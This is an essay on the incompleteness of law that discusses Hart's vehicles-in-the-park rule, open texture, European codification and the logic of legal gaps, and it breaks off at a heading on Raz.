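# The incompleteness of law, and how rules guide action without foreseeing every case

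## What it means for law to be incomplete

Legislators write laws in general words and in advance, so cases come up that they did not foresee. In some of these cases nobody can tell what the law requires, and in others the law is clear but the result is absurd. Legal philosophers discuss both as forms of the incompleteness of law. Some think a legal system always holds an answer if one looks hard enough, while others think judges sometimes have to make new law. Incompleteness is also a practical problem for anyone who has to write or follow rules.

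The usual example of incomplete law comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), which imagines a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. Four people might arrive at the gate: one who wants to drive the family car to the picnic tables, one on a bicycle, one driving an ambulance to a man who has collapsed by the pond, and one operating a drone that will deliver a parcel next to a bench.

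Hart thought a car was clearly a vehicle and a bicycle was a doubtful case. Later writers added many variations, including the ambulance, as Schlag (1999) recounts in *No Vehicles in the Park*. The drone is a modern version of the airplane, which Hart also listed as doubtful.

### The parts of a rule

A rule is a general norm that attaches a consequence to stated conditions. For example, a rule against bringing vehicles into the park applies only if someone brings a thing in, the thing is a vehicle, and the place is the park. If all three conditions are met, the act is an offence, presumably punishable by a fine.

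A rule also has a purpose, which the sign at the gate usually leaves out. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to Hart, the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller suggested that this rule might exist to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there from injury. The choice between these purposes doesn't matter for the family car, which is both noisy and dangerous, but it will matter later in this report.

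Everyone agrees that the car has to stay out, but Hart and Fuller disagreed about why this is so easy to see. Hart argued that people could not communicate unless general words had some standard instance that nobody doubts. A word like "vehicle" therefore has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by what he called a penumbra of debatable cases. Fuller thought the case is easy only because we can see roughly what the rule is for. He asked what Hart would do with a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

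Fifty years after the exchange, in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, the legal theorist Schauer (2008) identified a weakness in Fuller's argument. He argued that the truck is a good counterexample only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. This seems right, and the rest of the classification depends on it. People can grasp what the words cover before they ask what the rule is for, so what the words cover can differ from what the purpose requires. It does not follow that a judge should prefer the words when the two conflict.

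### Ways in which a rule can fall short

A term is vague when it has borderline cases, whether or not anyone foresaw them. In a rule that bans vehicles from a park, "vehicle" is vague because a bicycle is a borderline case. Any committee that writes such a rule knows about bicycles, so the difficulty does not come from ignorance of the facts.

To settle what a word such as "vehicle" means, American judges consult dictionaries, and some now search large collections of text, a method called legal corpus linguistics. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, compared both methods experimentally with the judgments of ordinary people and concluded that neither tracks those judgments reliably. The dictionary also suggests a broader meaning than the text collections do. A 1961 dictionary defines a vehicle as a "means of carrying or transporting something", which includes bicycles, but also roller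 skates and baby carriers. In the text collections, "vehicle" appears mostly near words such as "motor" and "electric", and "bicycle" is not among the words commonly found near it. Tobia warns against inferring much from that absence, because people accept many uses of a word that they seldom write down. The choice between a broad criterion and a narrow one remains, and Tobia doubts that any measurement of meaning can settle it.

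Lawmakers can make the choice themselves by adding a definition. The United States Code defines a vehicle to include "every description of carriage or other artificial contrivance" that people use, or could use, for transportation on land. This federal definition would not apply to a town's park rule, but the town could copy it. The bicycle would then clearly be a vehicle, and so would the baby carriage, the skateboard and the wheelchair, as Blackman (2010) noted in *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, a short and not very serious blog post. A definition can also ban too much and too little at once. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, describes judges who look at past cases and conclude that a vehicle is a thing with four wheels that carries a person on land, which would ban wheelchairs but let helicopters land on the grass.

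The drone raises a different kind of problem, which philosophers call open texture. A term that was clear in all familiar cases becomes doubtful in an unforeseen one. The rule's application to bicycles was doubtful from the day the sign went up, but the doubt about drones arose only once there were drones. A drone transports something, but it carries no passenger, has no wheels on the path, and spends most of its time in the air. Hart saw that human invention would keep producing such variants on the familiar, and he later attributed the difficulty to lawmakers' ignorance of the future. Courts have faced the problem too. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took his example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether an airplane was a vehicle under a federal statute about moving stolen vehicles across state lines.

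An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so a rule against vehicles in the park keeps it out. The objection is that the rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its purpose does not. Whether that is true here depends on the purpose. If the rule exists to protect people in the park, keeping out an ambulance that is coming to save one of them defeats that purpose. If the rule exists to keep the park quiet, a siren is what it was meant to prevent, and the reason to let the ambulance in is that saving a life matters more than the rule's purpose.

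A rule is under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose covers. The drone may be an example, since a drone that does not count as a vehicle can still be loud and injure someone. Fuller imagined a statute that is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It makes sleeping in a railway station an offence, and is plainly aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom. At three in the morning the police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. The statute's wording covers only the passenger, while its purpose covers only the man with the blanket. Schauer prefers this example to the truck because a truck on a pedestal that cannot drive away is arguably no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger was certainly asleep.

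The four cases lack the facts needed to illustrate the remaining defects. A conflict would arise if a second law obliged ambulance crews to take the fastest route to a patient and that route ran through the park, because the driver could not obey both laws. Lawyers can rank rules, for instance by preferring the later one or the more specific one, but these methods can also conflict, since the older law may be the more specific.

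Ambiguity means that a text has two or more separate meanings. A sign reading "No bicycles or scooters with motors" could ban all bicycles or only those with motors. Each reading may be precise, but the reader cannot tell which one the council meant. Vagueness is an unclear boundary within a single meaning. The two are not always easy to tell apart in practice. Tobia's broad and narrow criteria, for example, make "vehicle" look a little like a word with two meanings.

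A gap is a case for which the legal materials give no answer. The drone looks like one, but someone could reply that it is not a vehicle, that no other law prohibits it, and that whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted. Lawyers call this last step a closure rule, and whether legal systems contain one is disputed. The gap would be clearer if a law ordered the magistrate to fine offenders but no law gave an amount or a way to arrive at one, because a closure rule could not determine the amount.

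### Rules, standards and principles

Suppose the council replaces the sign with one that reads "Do not unreasonably endanger or disturb other visitors." This is a standard, a norm that leaves whoever applies it to judge which features of a case are decisive. "Drive with reasonable care" is the best-known example. The ambulance may now enter. The bicycle may enter at walking pace on a quiet morning, but perhaps not on a crowded Sunday. For the drone, the question is now how much of a nuisance it is, rather than whether it is a "vehicle".

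The standard works better in cases the council never imagined because it leaves more of the decision until later. But the cyclist at the gate now has to guess what a warden will think reasonable, and two wardens may disagree.

A principle is a reason for a result but does not settle it. The standard example is the New York case *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. As Schauer describes the statute of the time, anyone named in a will inherited unless there had been fraud, duress or incapacity when the testator made it. The court nevertheless refused to let Palmer inherit, relying on the principle that no one may profit from their own wrong. Unlike the park rule, which settles that a vehicle in the park is an offence, this principle can be outweighed. The law sometimes lets people profit from their wrongs. In many countries, for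 example, a trespasser who occupies land for long enough becomes its owner. The principle is still a reason against that result, but other reasons outweigh it.

### Three questions about one case

*Riggs* also helps separate three questions that people often confuse: whether the words settle the case, whether the law settles it, and whether the settled answer is right.

Schauer notes that the majority and the dissent agreed that the plain meaning of the statute favoured Palmer, but disagreed about what the law required. Even if Palmer should inherit according to the language of the statute, he argues, it does not follow that Palmer should inherit according to the law, because the law may include more than that statute. One could also agree with the dissent about the law and still find it abhorrent that a murderer should inherit.

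The answers can therefore differ in any given case. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a law officer who had arrested a mail carrier was charged under a statute that punished anyone who willfully obstructed the passage of the mail. The statute's words seem to cover the arrest, but the Supreme Court held that the statute did not extend to the officer. The word "vehicle" leaves the drone case open, but some aviation law might settle it. In the ambulance case, the words are clear and nearly everyone agrees about what the driver should do, but it is still open whether the legal system in force recognises an exception for emergencies.

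Hart wanted above all to separate what the law is from what it ought to be, at least in the core. In the penumbra, he accepted that a judge needs some idea of what the law ought to be. Fuller rejected even this limited separation, because he thought nobody could say what a rule requires without asking what it is supposed to achieve. One can distinguish the three questions without siding with Hart. Fuller in effect claims that the answer to one of them always depends partly on the answer to another, and that claim is easier to examine once the questions have separate names.

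### Plato's unfinished code

The problem is much older than Hart. In Plato's *Statesman* (1925 translation), the main speaker argues that no simple rule could prescribe what is best for everyone and for all time, because people and their actions differ and nothing in human life stays still. He compares law to a stubborn and ignorant man who lets no one question his orders, even when something better has turned up. But he says cities still need laws, because no lawmaker can sit beside each citizen for life. Similarly, a trainer with a whole class of athletes cannot work out what suits each physique, so he gives a general order that suits most of them. Aristotle later used the name *epieikeia*, or equity, for correcting a law where it goes wrong because it is general.

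Plato's last work, the *Laws*, is more practical. Its main speaker drafts a code for a new city, Magnesia, and tells the officials who will look after it that the draft is bound to contain "a host of omissions", as Stone quotes him in *The So-Called Unprovided-For Case*. He tells them to fill in the outline with the aim of promoting the citizens' virtue, which Stone lists as valor, purity, justice and wisdom. This is an early version of the idea that one completes a law by looking to its purpose.

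Plato also set a trial period of about ten years, during which each group of officials reports the omissions it finds in its own area and the guardians of the laws repair them. After that the laws become fixed, and anyone who wants to change them must plead necessity and win the agreement of all the officials, the whole people and the oracles of the gods. Most scholars think Plato wanted the guardians to go on improving the laws, but Reid, in *Changing the Laws of the Laws*, argues that after the trial period they may add to the laws but not alter them. If Reid is right, Plato's city, Magnesia, has a way to deal with matters the code leaves out but almost no way to fix an old rule that turns out to work badly.

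On either reading, ten years looks optimistic. It would be long enough to find out that the park rule keeps out ambulances, but someone starting in 1958 would have needed more time to find out about delivery drones. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist whom Hart quotes, wrote that perfect completeness in a system of law is "not attainable in fact", however skilfully people build it. If he is right, we need to ask how a rule can guide people whose situation its makers never imagined, and who or what should decide when it does not.

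## Why lawmakers cannot provide for every case

The best-known argument for Austin's claim is Hart's. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart wrote that lawmakers work under two handicaps because they are "men, not gods". They cannot know every combination of circumstances that the future will bring, which he called relative ignorance of fact. He thought this ignorance also leaves them partly undecided about what they want, which he called relative indeterminacy of aim.

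### From ignorance to undecided aims

Hart argues that if the world had only a finite number of features, and lawmakers knew all of them and every way they could combine, lawmakers could decide every case in advance. Nobody who applied their rules would ever have to make a fresh choice. But Hart says that we do not live in such a world and that no human legislator could have this knowledge, so some cases will come up that nobody has considered.

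Hart uses the example of a toy car to show that unforeseen cases leave lawmakers' aims unsettled. A council that bans vehicles from a park has some clear examples in mind, such as cars, buses and motorcycles, and has decided that it would rather have a quiet park than let them in. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The council has never considered whether it would give up a little quiet for children who enjoy such toys, so it has no view for the park warden to discover. Someone has to choose between the quiet and the children's enjoyment, and that choice both makes the council's aim more definite and settles whether a toy car counts as a "vehicle" under this rule.

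On this account, having an aim means having chosen one thing over others that conflict with it. A council cannot choose between quiet and something it has not thought of, so when it announces that it wants a quiet park, it tells us only that it prefers quiet to traffic.

Hart's premise seems to be true of the aims that people actually have, but some possible aims do settle cases that nobody has imagined. If the council had resolved that quiet comes before everything else, it would have decided the case of the toy car without ever thinking of toy cars. It would also have decided to keep out the ambulance, which is why few councils would sincerely pass such a resolution.

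Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, raises another difficulty. Hart's judge infers the lawmakers' aim from the words of the rule and the clear examples they cover. Hart could instead have told the judge to search the records, or to ask what the lawmakers would have said if they had considered the case. This last question is easy to answer for the ambulance, since nearly any council would have let it in. It may have no answer for the toy car, because a council of parents might have voted differently from a council of retired neighbours, and the same council might have voted differently on another evening. The lawmakers' aim is therefore sometimes indeterminate, but this affects fewer cases than their ignorance does.

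Hart does not think the choice, when it comes, has to be arbitrary. He compares rules with teaching by example. If a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch, the boy has to guess whether it matters which hand he used. Telling the boy that every man must take off his hat seems to remove the guesswork, but Hart argues that in an unforeseen case the verbal rule works much like the example. The warden can only ask whether the toy car is enough like an ordinary car in the relevant respects, and the rule's purpose helps determine which respects matter.

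Hart also admits that lawmakers could avoid the choice if they wanted to. The council could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor and apply that definition in every case. Hart calls this approach formalism and objects that it settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He claims that lawmakers cannot know whether they would want the results, not that it is impossible to write a rule that settles every case. A sign reading "Nobody may enter the park" comes close to being such a rule. Bix concludes from passages like this that Hart gave policy reasons for leaving judges some discretion, but did not prove from the nature of language that they must have it. Bix adds that Hart writes throughout as if "we" both make the rule and apply it. In most legal systems a judge applies somebody else's rule, so even if a case calls for a choice, it is a further question whether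 the judge should make it.

### Counting the cases

Suppose a council tried to decide every case at the park gate in advance, and thirty yes-or-no features could matter, such as whether the thing has a motor, whether it carries a passenger, whether someone is ill and whether it is Sunday. These features can combine in 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, ways. If the council decided one combination every second without stopping, it would need about 34 years. With forty features, it would need about 35,000 years.

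Councils write general rules instead of listing every combination of features. "No vehicles in the park" sets three conditions, which fix three of the thirty features and leave the other twenty-seven open. The rule therefore decides all 134,217,728 combinations in which those conditions hold.

The short rule gives the right result in every case only if the twenty-seven features it omits never matter. One of them is whether someone is dying, so the council may need to add an exception for emergencies. The rule can stay short as long as few features make a difference. Hart gives killing as an example. The law can simply forbid it, because very little could change our view of a killing, and what could, such as self-defence, is easy to describe. Due care on the road depends on many more circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening is usually little trouble for a driver, but the delay could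 be fatal if a passenger is bleeding heavily on the way to hospital. The law therefore uses a standard for due care, and drivers may learn only afterwards, from a court, what it required of them.

The lawmaker has a better defence, which is that features can matter in combination but probably seldom matter only in large combinations. The council could start with an ordinary visit to the park and change one, two or three of the thirty features at a time. That makes 30 single changes, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, or 4,525 cases, which would take about an hour and a quarter to consider at one a second. The council would miss anything that depended on four or more features at once, but it would catch most of what people complain about. The number of possible cases therefore does not establish Hart's premise by itself, because even a billion cases can be manageable if most of them are alike.

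The main difficulty is features that are not on the list. A council can check combinations of its thirty features, but it needs another list to find what it left out. A new feature also splits every case the council thought it had decided into one with the feature and one without, and the council had considered only the one without. For most of history, for instance, the woman who gave birth to a child was also the woman whose egg it came from. Once medicine made it possible for these to be different women, there were two cases to decide under every rule that used the word "mother", where there had been one. Nobody could find out which woman the lawmakers had meant, because they had not distinguished between the two.

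### Waismann's open texture

Hart borrowed the term "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher who belonged to the Vienna Circle and later broke with one of its main doctrines. That doctrine held that a statement has meaning only if someone could verify it, and that its meaning is the method of verifying it (Thornton 2023, *Closing In on Open Texture*). In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", Waismann argued that nobody could conclusively verify a statement about ordinary things.

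To verify conclusively that something is gold, we would need a definition of "gold" that ruled out every possible doubt. But we have limited the concept only in certain directions, such as by distinguishing gold from silver and platinum. If a metal passed every chemical test for gold and then gave off a new kind of radiation, our definition would not settle whether to call it gold. We could add a clause about radiation, but not about things nobody has imagined. Waismann, whom Bix quotes, also held that there is "no maximum description" of a real thing, because there is always more to learn about it.

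Jewellers do not hesitate over the word "gold", so it is not vague in the way that "pink" is, but an unexpected discovery could make it vague. Waismann described open texture as something like this possibility of vagueness. A legislature can at least partly cure existing vagueness by drawing a line, but no line can rule out the doubts that a future discovery might raise about a word.

A regulation in Ontario forbids people in certain areas to take or possess a bullfrog unless its tibia is at least five centimetres long. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, suggests that the drafters may have chosen a measurement to avoid imprecise phrases such as "adult bullfrog". He asks about a frog with one tibia above the limit and one below it, and about a frog with a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. The measurement removed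 borderline cases between large and small frogs, but it does not settle cases where a frog has no single tibia length to compare with the limit.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues, among other objections, that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge, and that he was wrong to treat open texture as possible vagueness. The example of the radioactive metal does leave it unclear whether we lack a fact about the metal or a decision about the word. But a lawmaker who has to write the rule today has neither, so the result is much the same.

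Waismann himself drew the comparison with law. He called the idea of a closed system of laws that would last for all time a "Utopian fantasy", and said that every legal system has gaps that people notice only when particular events reveal them. He thought a concept is good if it serves the purpose people devised it for, so he did not see these gaps as a defect to lament. Followers of Wittgenstein have gone further and argued that if no concept could be complete, it makes little sense to call any of them incomplete. Bix slightly prefers their wording but regards the dispute as one of style.

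According to Bix, Hart kept Waismann's term "open texture" but changed nearly everything else. Waismann worried about bizarre events, such as a cat growing to an enormous size or a friend vanishing, while Hart worried about ordinary things that lawmakers could easily have imagined but didn't, such as roller skates when they were thinking of cars. Waismann was also writing about words that describe things, while Hart was writing about rules that courts apply. If a friend in the park calls a skateboard "that vehicle", we find it quaint but understand her. A rule has to guide many people on many occasions, so its exact scope matters in a way that the scope of a casual remark does not. Thornton agrees that the two men were discussing different things and partly blames translation. Waismann's German phrase means "the porosity of concepts", and the English term leaves out "concepts", which made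 it easier for lawyers to apply it to law in general.

Bix suggests a way to connect the two ideas. If a very patient drafter listed dozens of things that might be vehicles and wrote a clause for each, skates and golf carts would no longer cause trouble, and the remaining surprises would increasingly resemble Waismann's. Careful drafting therefore makes unforeseen cases rarer and stranger but never eliminates them.

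Flores (2011), in *H. L. A. Hart's Moderate Indeterminacy Thesis Reconsidered*, argues that the open texture of language does not by itself show that law has an open texture. If all language has an open texture, then so does the wording of the law, but the law may have something other than its wording to settle a case. This is a fair objection to anyone who tries to derive gaps in the law from Waismann's account of open texture alone. It is a weaker objection to Hart's own argument, which depends on what lawmakers know and have decided and would still apply if they wrote in a perfectly precise language.

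### Rules for applying rules

Lawyers have long tried to deal with doubtful words by adopting rules of interpretation, called canons. The council could add a canon to its sign, for example that officials must give words their ordinary meaning. This helps until two officials disagree about whether the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" includes a bicycle. The council could then add a second canon on how to find the ordinary meaning, perhaps by looking in a good dictionary, but it would soon have to explain which dictionaries are good. Hart thought canons could reduce uncertainty but not remove it, because they are themselves general rules, use general terms, and cannot provide for their own interpretation any more than other rules can.

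The argument is older than Hart. Kant observed in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that a rule for applying rules would itself require judgment to apply. He concluded that judgment is a talent people can practise but cannot learn by instruction. Wittgenstein argued in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that an interpretation only adds another formula, which someone still has to apply, so people must sometimes grasp a rule without interpreting it.

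This regress shows that no set of rules, however long, can be applied without people who recognise cases for themselves. The same would be true even in Hart's imaginary world of finite features. If the council had decided all 1,073,741,824 combinations, someone at the gate would still have to recognise which one had just arrived, although the answer might never be doubtful and so might leave no choice to make. The regress does not show that every rule is uncertain, because in most cases nobody asks for a second rule, as when the driver of the family car reads the sign and turns round.

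### The Prussian code and the French reply

Frederick II of Prussia came about as close as any ruler to testing whether a state could legislate for everything. He distrusted judges, and in 1779, when a miller named Arnold lost a lawsuit against his landlord, a count, Frederick decided that the judges had taken bribes. He reversed the judgment and imprisoned those he held responsible. According to Lücke (2012), in *The European Natural Law Codes*, Frederick was possibly quite wrong about the bribes. The following year he ordered that a state commission, rather than judges, should resolve ambiguities in legislation. Lücke connects the order with Montesquieu's view that judges should apply the law as written, without adding to it or subtracting from it by interpretation.

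The Prussian code that came into force in 1794 had 19,194 sections, according to Hellwege (2012) in *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten (ALR)*. It was so long partly because it covered constitutional, criminal and feudal law as well as private law, whereas the French and Austrian codes that people compare it with covered much less. Many of its rules are quite abstract, but others are specific, such as one that obliges healthy mothers to breastfeed. In some places, Hellwege writes, the drafters aimed to solve each possible case and leave no room for interpretation, and his example runs for 68 consecutive sections.

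If each of the 19,194 sections had dealt with a single combination of yes-or-no features, as in the park example, they could have covered every combination of fourteen features but not of fifteen. The drafters therefore had to rely on general words, like other lawmakers.

The drafters also drew on the Prussian administration and consulted scholars and merchants from Hamburg and Lübeck. They published a draft in stages between 1784 and 1788 so that experts and the public could comment before the text was finished. Prussia still began a full revision in 1817, partly to bring the code up to date, but the revision failed.

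The ban on interpretation also failed in practice. Hellwege reports that courts came to read the code in the light of Roman law, which it had replaced, so judges were evidently interpreting it. The code's own introduction contained rules on how to interpret statutes, which would have been unnecessary if the sections had left nothing to interpret. Frederick must also have expected ambiguities, since he set up a commission to resolve them. Prussia was not unusual. *Codification Movements*, a survey of the European codes, describes the exclusion of judge-made law as a principle of codification but adds that no code could carry it out fully.

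The Prussian example is an imperfect test of Hart's argument. Much of the code aged badly because it tried to preserve a social order of nobles, burghers and farmers that reformers soon began to dismantle, and a law can be out of date without having gaps. Its insurance law lasted rather well, though. The continued need for interpretation is better evidence, since both Hart's argument and the regress would lead us to expect it.

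In *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code*, Portalis, Tronchet and their colleagues told the French government that foreseeing everything was "a goal impossible to attain". The Department of Justice Canada's online edition dates the speech to 21 January 1801 and the code's enactment to 1804. The drafters' main reason was that laws stay as written while people never stop acting, so thousands of unexpected questions reach judges as soon as a code is finished. They concluded that statutes should lay down general principles and leave the particulars to judges and legal scholars. But they did not want a very short code either, and thought that a large trading nation needed more law than early Rome had.

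Portalis and his fellow drafters had also recently seen French courts send litigants to the legislature whenever the law seemed missing or obscure, because judges were not allowed to interpret it. The country's highest court treated this practice as a denial of justice. The drafters argued that a lawmaker who rules on a live dispute is no better protected against surprises than a court. Such a ruling would come too late for people who had already acted and would invite suspicions of bias, and a legislature that gave many of them would have no time for anything else. The drafters preferred to rely on the cautious discretion of a judge whose rulings a higher court could overturn. The finished code obliged judges to decide even where the law was silent.

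They made an exception for crime. When two people claim the same field in a civil dispute, someone has to decide who gets it, but when the state accuses a citizen of something no law covers, there is nothing to judge. They concluded that criminal law needs specific enactments and no additions by judges. This exception limits their argument, because lawmakers can safely leave cases out where silence has an acceptable result. Even then, it can be doubtful whether a given act falls under the enactment.

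### Whether better information would help

One could respond that lawmakers just need to know more. Frederick's officials had letters from merchants, while a modern legislature has statistics, simulations and forecasts. Hart spoke only of relative ignorance, and he accepted that the future is harder to anticipate in some areas than in others.

The response is correct for many cases, which lawmakers fail to foresee only because they did not consider them. Records of emergency calls would have been enough to predict that someone would one day collapse by the pond, and roller skates and toy cars are no harder to predict. Better information would considerably reduce what Hart calls ignorance of fact.

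No improvement in data about familiar features would answer Waismann's point about undiscovered ones. A forecaster can estimate how often known features will occur and combine, but has to describe a feature before counting it. A forecaster in 1958 would have had to think of delivery drones before predicting that they would annoy people on park benches.

Information has a less straightforward effect on aims. Suppose the council learns that forty children a week will bring toy cars and that two hundred visitors will hear them. It can then vote early and settle its aim for toy cars. But the figures do not settle how it should vote, and each further forecast gives it another question to vote on. Portalis and colleagues noted that some particulars are too contentious for a statute, and a council that cannot agree about toy cars may still disagree after seeing the numbers. Information removes the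 indeterminacy only if people are also willing and able to choose. The public must also be able to use the resulting law, and the French drafters doubted that any body of law could anticipate every case and still be understandable to an ordinary citizen.

The regress is unaffected because it never depended on a shortage of facts. Replacing general rules with a separate instruction to each person on each occasion, the idea behind what some legal scholars call microdirectives, would not end it either. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, whom Flores quotes, considered a similar instruction, in which one official orders another to arrest a particular man. The second official must still decide when, where and how to make the arrest, and those decisions depend on circumstances that the first official did not foresee and mostly could not have foreseen.

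## Whether the law ever runs out of answers

Lawmakers cannot decide every case in advance, but the law may still answer the cases they missed, either through a general rule that covers them or through unwritten principles. Four twentieth-century legal philosophers disagreed about this. Hans Kelsen thought the law has no gaps, and that what people call gaps are answers they dislike. Joseph Raz thought the law has gaps where it is vague or its sources conflict, but not where it is silent. Hart thought judges sometimes have to make new law, while Ronald Dworkin thought the law almost always contains a right answer. They did not all mean the same thing by "gap", so the term needs an exact definition.

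### A gap in a table of cases

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin treated a legal problem as a question about what someone must or may do across a range of possible situations. Their main example, as Navarro and Rodríguez describe it in *Legal Indeterminacy* (2014), comes from Argentine law. Someone who possesses another person's land transfers it to a third person, and the owner wants it back. The question is in which situations the third person must return it.

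In this example, Bruno transfers Ana's land to Carla. According to *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa* (Rodríguez 1999), the Argentine code made Carla's duty to return the land depend on three features: whether Bruno acted in good faith, whether Carla did, and whether Carla paid. Good faith here means roughly not knowing that the land was someone else's. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, which Alchourrón and Bulygin call the universe of cases. The two possible solutions are that Carla must return the land and that she may keep it. A gap is a case that the rules connect with no solution.

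Suppose a simplified code has three rules. Carla must return the land if she acted in bad faith. She must also return it if she paid nothing. She may keep it if she and Bruno both acted in good faith and she paid.

| Case | Bruno in good faith | Carla in good faith | Carla paid | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | May keep |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Must return |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Must return |
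| 4 | Yes | No | No | Must return |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Must return |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Must return |
| 8 | No | No | No | Must return |

The rules leave case 5 open. In this case, Bruno knew the land was not his, but Carla did not know and paid him for it. The two rules that would make Carla return the land do not apply, because she was honest and paid. The rule that would let her keep it does not apply either, because Bruno was dishonest. These rules are only an illustration. Rodríguez reports that the open case in the real code was the one in which both seller and buyer acted in good faith and the buyer paid.

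A gap differs from a conflict, in which the rules give a case two incompatible solutions. Chiassoni (2021), in *Legal Gaps*, imagines a system with two rules, one requiring citizens to pay an income tax and one forbidding farmers to pay it. The rules conflict for a citizen who farms, and they leave a gap for a foreigner who does not farm, at least if they were supposed to deal with such people. Chiassoni points out that if we take the rules to concern only people who are citizens or farmers, this foreigner falls outside them. Nobody thinks a rule about vehicles in a park has a gap merely because it does not settle whether visitors may whistle. Carla's case is harder to dismiss this way, because she and Ana claim the same land.

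To use the table, we also have to know which row a case belongs in. If Carla had heard a rumour about Bruno and ignored it, we might know everything she heard and still doubt whether she acted in good faith. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this a gap of recognition. If nobody can prove what she heard, there is what they call a gap of knowledge, which courts usually handle with presumptions and rules about who has to prove what.

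These distinctions remove some of the disagreement about whether gaps exist. The German jurist Hermann Kantorowicz thought every legal system must have gaps, while Kelsen thought gaps were impossible. They could both be right because, as Chiassoni notes, Kantorowicz was talking about norms with unclear meanings and Kelsen was talking about missing norms.

### Kelsen's closure rule

Kelsen would deny that case 5 is a gap. *A joghézag fogalmáról és a joghézagok szükségszerűségéről* (Szerletics 2026) sets out his argument. In a lawsuit, one party claims that the other has a legal duty. If a valid norm imposes that duty, the judge grants the claim, and if no norm does, the judge dismisses it. Kelsen thought the judge applies the law either way, because the legal order includes a general proposition that people are free to do anything they have no duty to refrain from. No rule requires Carla to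 return the land, so the judge would be applying the law in dismissing Ana's claim.

Kelsen thought that lawyers who complain about a gap are comparing the law with one they would consider better or more just. Szerletics gives an example from the Hungarian jurist Gyula Moór. In early twentieth-century Hungary, theft covered only movable things, and electricity did not count as one, so in principle a person who tapped the supply was not a thief. On Kelsen's view, the law had an answer, and anyone who called this a gap wanted a different law. His view is convincing for criminal charges, where acquittal is an acceptable result when no rule covers the act, as Portalis and his fellow drafters had argued.

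Kelsen took a similar view of "technical gaps", where a law orders something without supplying the means. If a statute requires the election of a council but does not describe the procedure, he thought any procedure would be lawful. He also considered a case where only the president can convene an assembly, only the assembly can elect a president, and there is currently no president. He called the law in this case senseless but not incomplete, since it has a rule about who convenes the assembly.

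Kelsen would presumably also say that a magistrate who has to impose a fine may choose any amount if no law sets one. This makes the law complete only by counting "whatever the official decides" as an answer. Many people who believe the law has gaps mainly mean that officials have such choices, and Kelsen agrees that they do.

Alchourrón and Bulygin objected that the closure rule, "whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted", is ambiguous because "permitted" can mean either that no norm prohibits an act (the weak sense) or that some norm permits it (the strong sense). Rodríguez explains that in the weak sense, the rule means only that the law does not prohibit what it does not prohibit. This is true of every legal system and compatible with any number of gaps. In case 5, the rule adds nothing to the table, which already showed that no rule requires Carla to return the land.

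In the strong sense, the closure rule means that whenever no norm prohibits an act, some norm permits it. This is false of the simplified code, whose only permission does not cover case 5. It becomes true if the lawmakers enact the closure rule as a fourth rule, which would fill row 5 with "may keep". But lawmakers need not enact such a norm, and logic alone does not supply it, so whether a legal system has gaps of this kind depends on what its lawmakers and courts have done.

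The closure rule's simple wording also hides two assumptions. Lawmakers who enact it have to assume that they would want Carla to keep the land in every case they forgot to mention, and that being free to keep it is enough to protect her. But nothing in the three rules stops Ana from moving back in, so the closure rule seems to permit that too. Rodríguez notes that a system that protected acts it didn't prohibit would need a norm against interfering with them.

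Lawmakers could also choose the opposite default. Barbosa and Schang (2024), in *Legal Gaps and their Logical Forms*, discuss two closure rules identified by the Polish philosopher Jan Woleński: whatever is not prohibited is permitted, and whatever is not permitted is prohibited. In the standard logic of permission the two are equivalent, because "permitted" means "not prohibited". They differ if the words cover only what lawmakers have expressly prohibited or permitted. No rule expressly permits Carla to keep the land, so under the second rule she must return it. Woleński applied a rule of this kind to public institutions, which have only the powers that the law expressly gives them. A legal system can therefore use one default for citizens and the opposite for officials.

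The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio thought the difficulty lay in choosing between two ways of reasoning. In Barbosa and Schang's example, a sign in a lift prohibits smoking cigarettes. We could infer that everything else is permitted, including electronic cigarettes, or that similar acts are prohibited too. For Bobbio, the law has a gap when both inferences are available and no further rule settles which to draw. In case 5, Carla resembles the honest buyer in case 1, who keeps the land, but one could also infer from the mention of Bruno's good faith that she may not keep the land without it. Barbosa and Schang object that Bobbio turns a missing rule into a conflict between two rules. The objection seems fair, but Bobbio was right that the absence of a rule does not by itself favour either party.

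### Raz on vagueness, conflict and silence

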